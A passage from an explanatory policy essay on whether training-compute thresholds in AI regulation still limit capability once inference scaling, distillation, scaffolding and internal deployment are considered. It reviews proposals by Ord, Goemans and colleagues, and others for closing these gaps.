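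A regulator also needs to check what companies report. Estimates of training compute based on chips differ from those based on model size by a factor of 1.4 on average, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. Long reasoning makes this check less reliable, because a high score may come from inference rather than an undeclared training run. Testers would have to compare models at similar inference budgets.

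### Could inference defeat a training threshold?

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. This implies that each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 22 times more inference. At the rate of 15 measured in Hex, the model would need only 3,375 times more inference in total. The example fits the measured rates, but it works only if performance keeps improving as inference increases 10,000 times.

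Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a limit on training compute still caps what a model can do, although regulators should allow for gains from inference. In public test results, gains from longer reasoning shrink and eventually stop, while models with more training score higher at any given token budget.

However, Ruiloba Portilla's data covers single benchmark runs, not repeated attempts filtered for correct answers. When answers can be checked reliably, as in formal mathematics, repeated attempts can keep helping long after a single chain of thought has stopped improving. The plateaus are therefore better evidence about ordinary use than about a determined group working on one problem whose answers it can check.

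The size of the safety margin depends on where the plateau lies. Suppose a regulator wants to keep systems below the performance of a model with 10²⁶ FLOP of training and ordinary inference. The table shows how low the training limit would have to be:

| Useful increase in inference | Training limit at an exchange rate of 15 (FLOP) | Training limit at an exchange rate of 100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
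| 100 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 times | 4 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |

The MIRI team's ceiling of 10²⁴ is low enough if the plateau comes before a 225-fold increase at a rate of 15, or before a 10,000-fold increase at a rate of 100. Both thresholds assume that training methods don't improve, so a real limit would need a further margin for that.

DeepSeek-R1, a model below the EU threshold, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of its time. Caparelli Piochi presents this as a case where inference separated capability from training compute. The match is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute. It doesn't show how much of R1's performance came from inference and how much from efficient training.

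Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Models with more training can also use extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the threshold. Ord recommends testing models with large inference budgets and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. The EU could also rely more on measured capabilities under the existing AI Act, but California could not do so under SB 53.

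A shift towards inference would also change what regulators have to watch. If a new model needs 100 times more inference to reach a certain level, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. This slows the model's spread through the economy. But a thief who wants help with a few dangerous tasks would not need many copies, so a larger number of stolen or openly available models could become dangerous. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, which makes chip export controls and monitoring of large sites less effective.

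### Cheaper training data

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about developers using inference to make training data. Developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of text, and small models can generate data cheaply. Models shrank by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. The cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a given level of performance fell about 73-fold a year, although the estimate varied greatly with the performance level and the method.

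Ruiloba Portilla calls falling prices circumstantial evidence that developers are repeatedly distilling longer reasoning into new models. Prices also fall for reasons that don't affect a FLOP count, such as cheaper chips. But if each useful example takes fewer operations to generate, a developer can generate more of them under the same limit. A plateau in what one model gains from longer reasoning does little to keep the limit effective, because the next model may start from a higher level.

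### Gains outside the model

Companies can improve a system without changing its base model in ways that go beyond longer reasoning. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three current sources of such gains:

- **Inference**, including better ways to use it. With one new method of combining attempts, a 4-billion-weight model matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini at high effort.
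- **Systems**, meaning tools and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Assets** that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or specialized equipment.

A developer can't try every such addition before release. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. They also want developers to keep testing released models as new methods appear.

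Regulators could supplement rules for models with rules for the systems built on them, the organisations behind them and the agents that act for users. Cloud companies could also look for suspicious use. A sudden rise in inference together with signs of dangerous content might justify a closer look at a customer's activity. But a harmless project may use as much inference as a harmful one, and inspecting customers' work raises serious privacy problems.

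Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. They agree that rules for models remain important, and many of the most impressive systems use leading models. But they answer that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as cheaper systems improve, even if the leading models stay ahead. They also concede that many of their alternatives face legal and practical obstacles, but they want research on these alternatives to start before the existing rules fail.

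Caparelli Piochi proposes narrower additions to the EU's code of practice, each aimed at a gap in the current rules:

| Gap | Proposed reform |
|---|---|
| A model below the training threshold can reach leading performance through inference | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget per call |
| Safety tests at one budget miss what the model can do at a higher one | Developers test at the largest budget they offer |
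| Auditors can't see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer | Developers keep records of reasoning in high-risk uses |

The second reform would be the most useful for setting a limit, because it measures the combined effect of training and inference. The first gives regulators a figure for each call but doesn't cover an agent that makes hundreds of calls. It also can't control an open model that people run on their own computers, so Caparelli Piochi would have the model's developer publish the information instead. Neither reform covers distillation. Records of reasoning help only if they reflect what the model did.

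Caparelli Piochi also writes that an agent's total inference can far exceed its model's training compute. This is plausible for all of a model's users combined, but not for an ordinary single task. Suppose an agent built on a model with 100 billion weights makes 500 calls and writes 50,000 tokens in each. The task would use 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute needed to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens. Comparing an agent's inference with training compute would therefore be a poor way to identify dangerous tasks.

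### Models that stay inside a company

A company can also use a powerful model without releasing it. Ord points out that inference during training counts towards the EU threshold, but that the threshold leads to oversight only when the company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its best model much more capable without telling anyone outside the company.

The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that secretly used its own general-purpose model to decide on loans would probably be covered. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

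The hardest case is a model that helps make the next one. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example is used only inside the company, to write training data for the student. The company could call this use research, while a regulator could argue that it is essential for the student, which the company sells. Even if the compute used for the teacher's attempts counts towards the student's total, the compute used to train the teacher does not.

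Such a company would have plenty of inference compute. Chips that train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days can do 10²⁴ operations a day. If they ran as efficiently during inference, they could produce the teacher's 10 million attempts in one day. In practice they would take longer, but the company could still generate large amounts of data without any outside customers.

Limits on the training run itself don't have this gap. The MIRI team's proposal would ban large runs or require approval for them, whether or not the developer planned to release the model, although inspectors would still have to find undeclared runs. Ord suggests a less restrictive remedy, making companies disclose what their unreleased systems can do and how they plan to improve them. This requirement would have to apply to the company as a whole, since there may be no release to trigger rules for a particular model.
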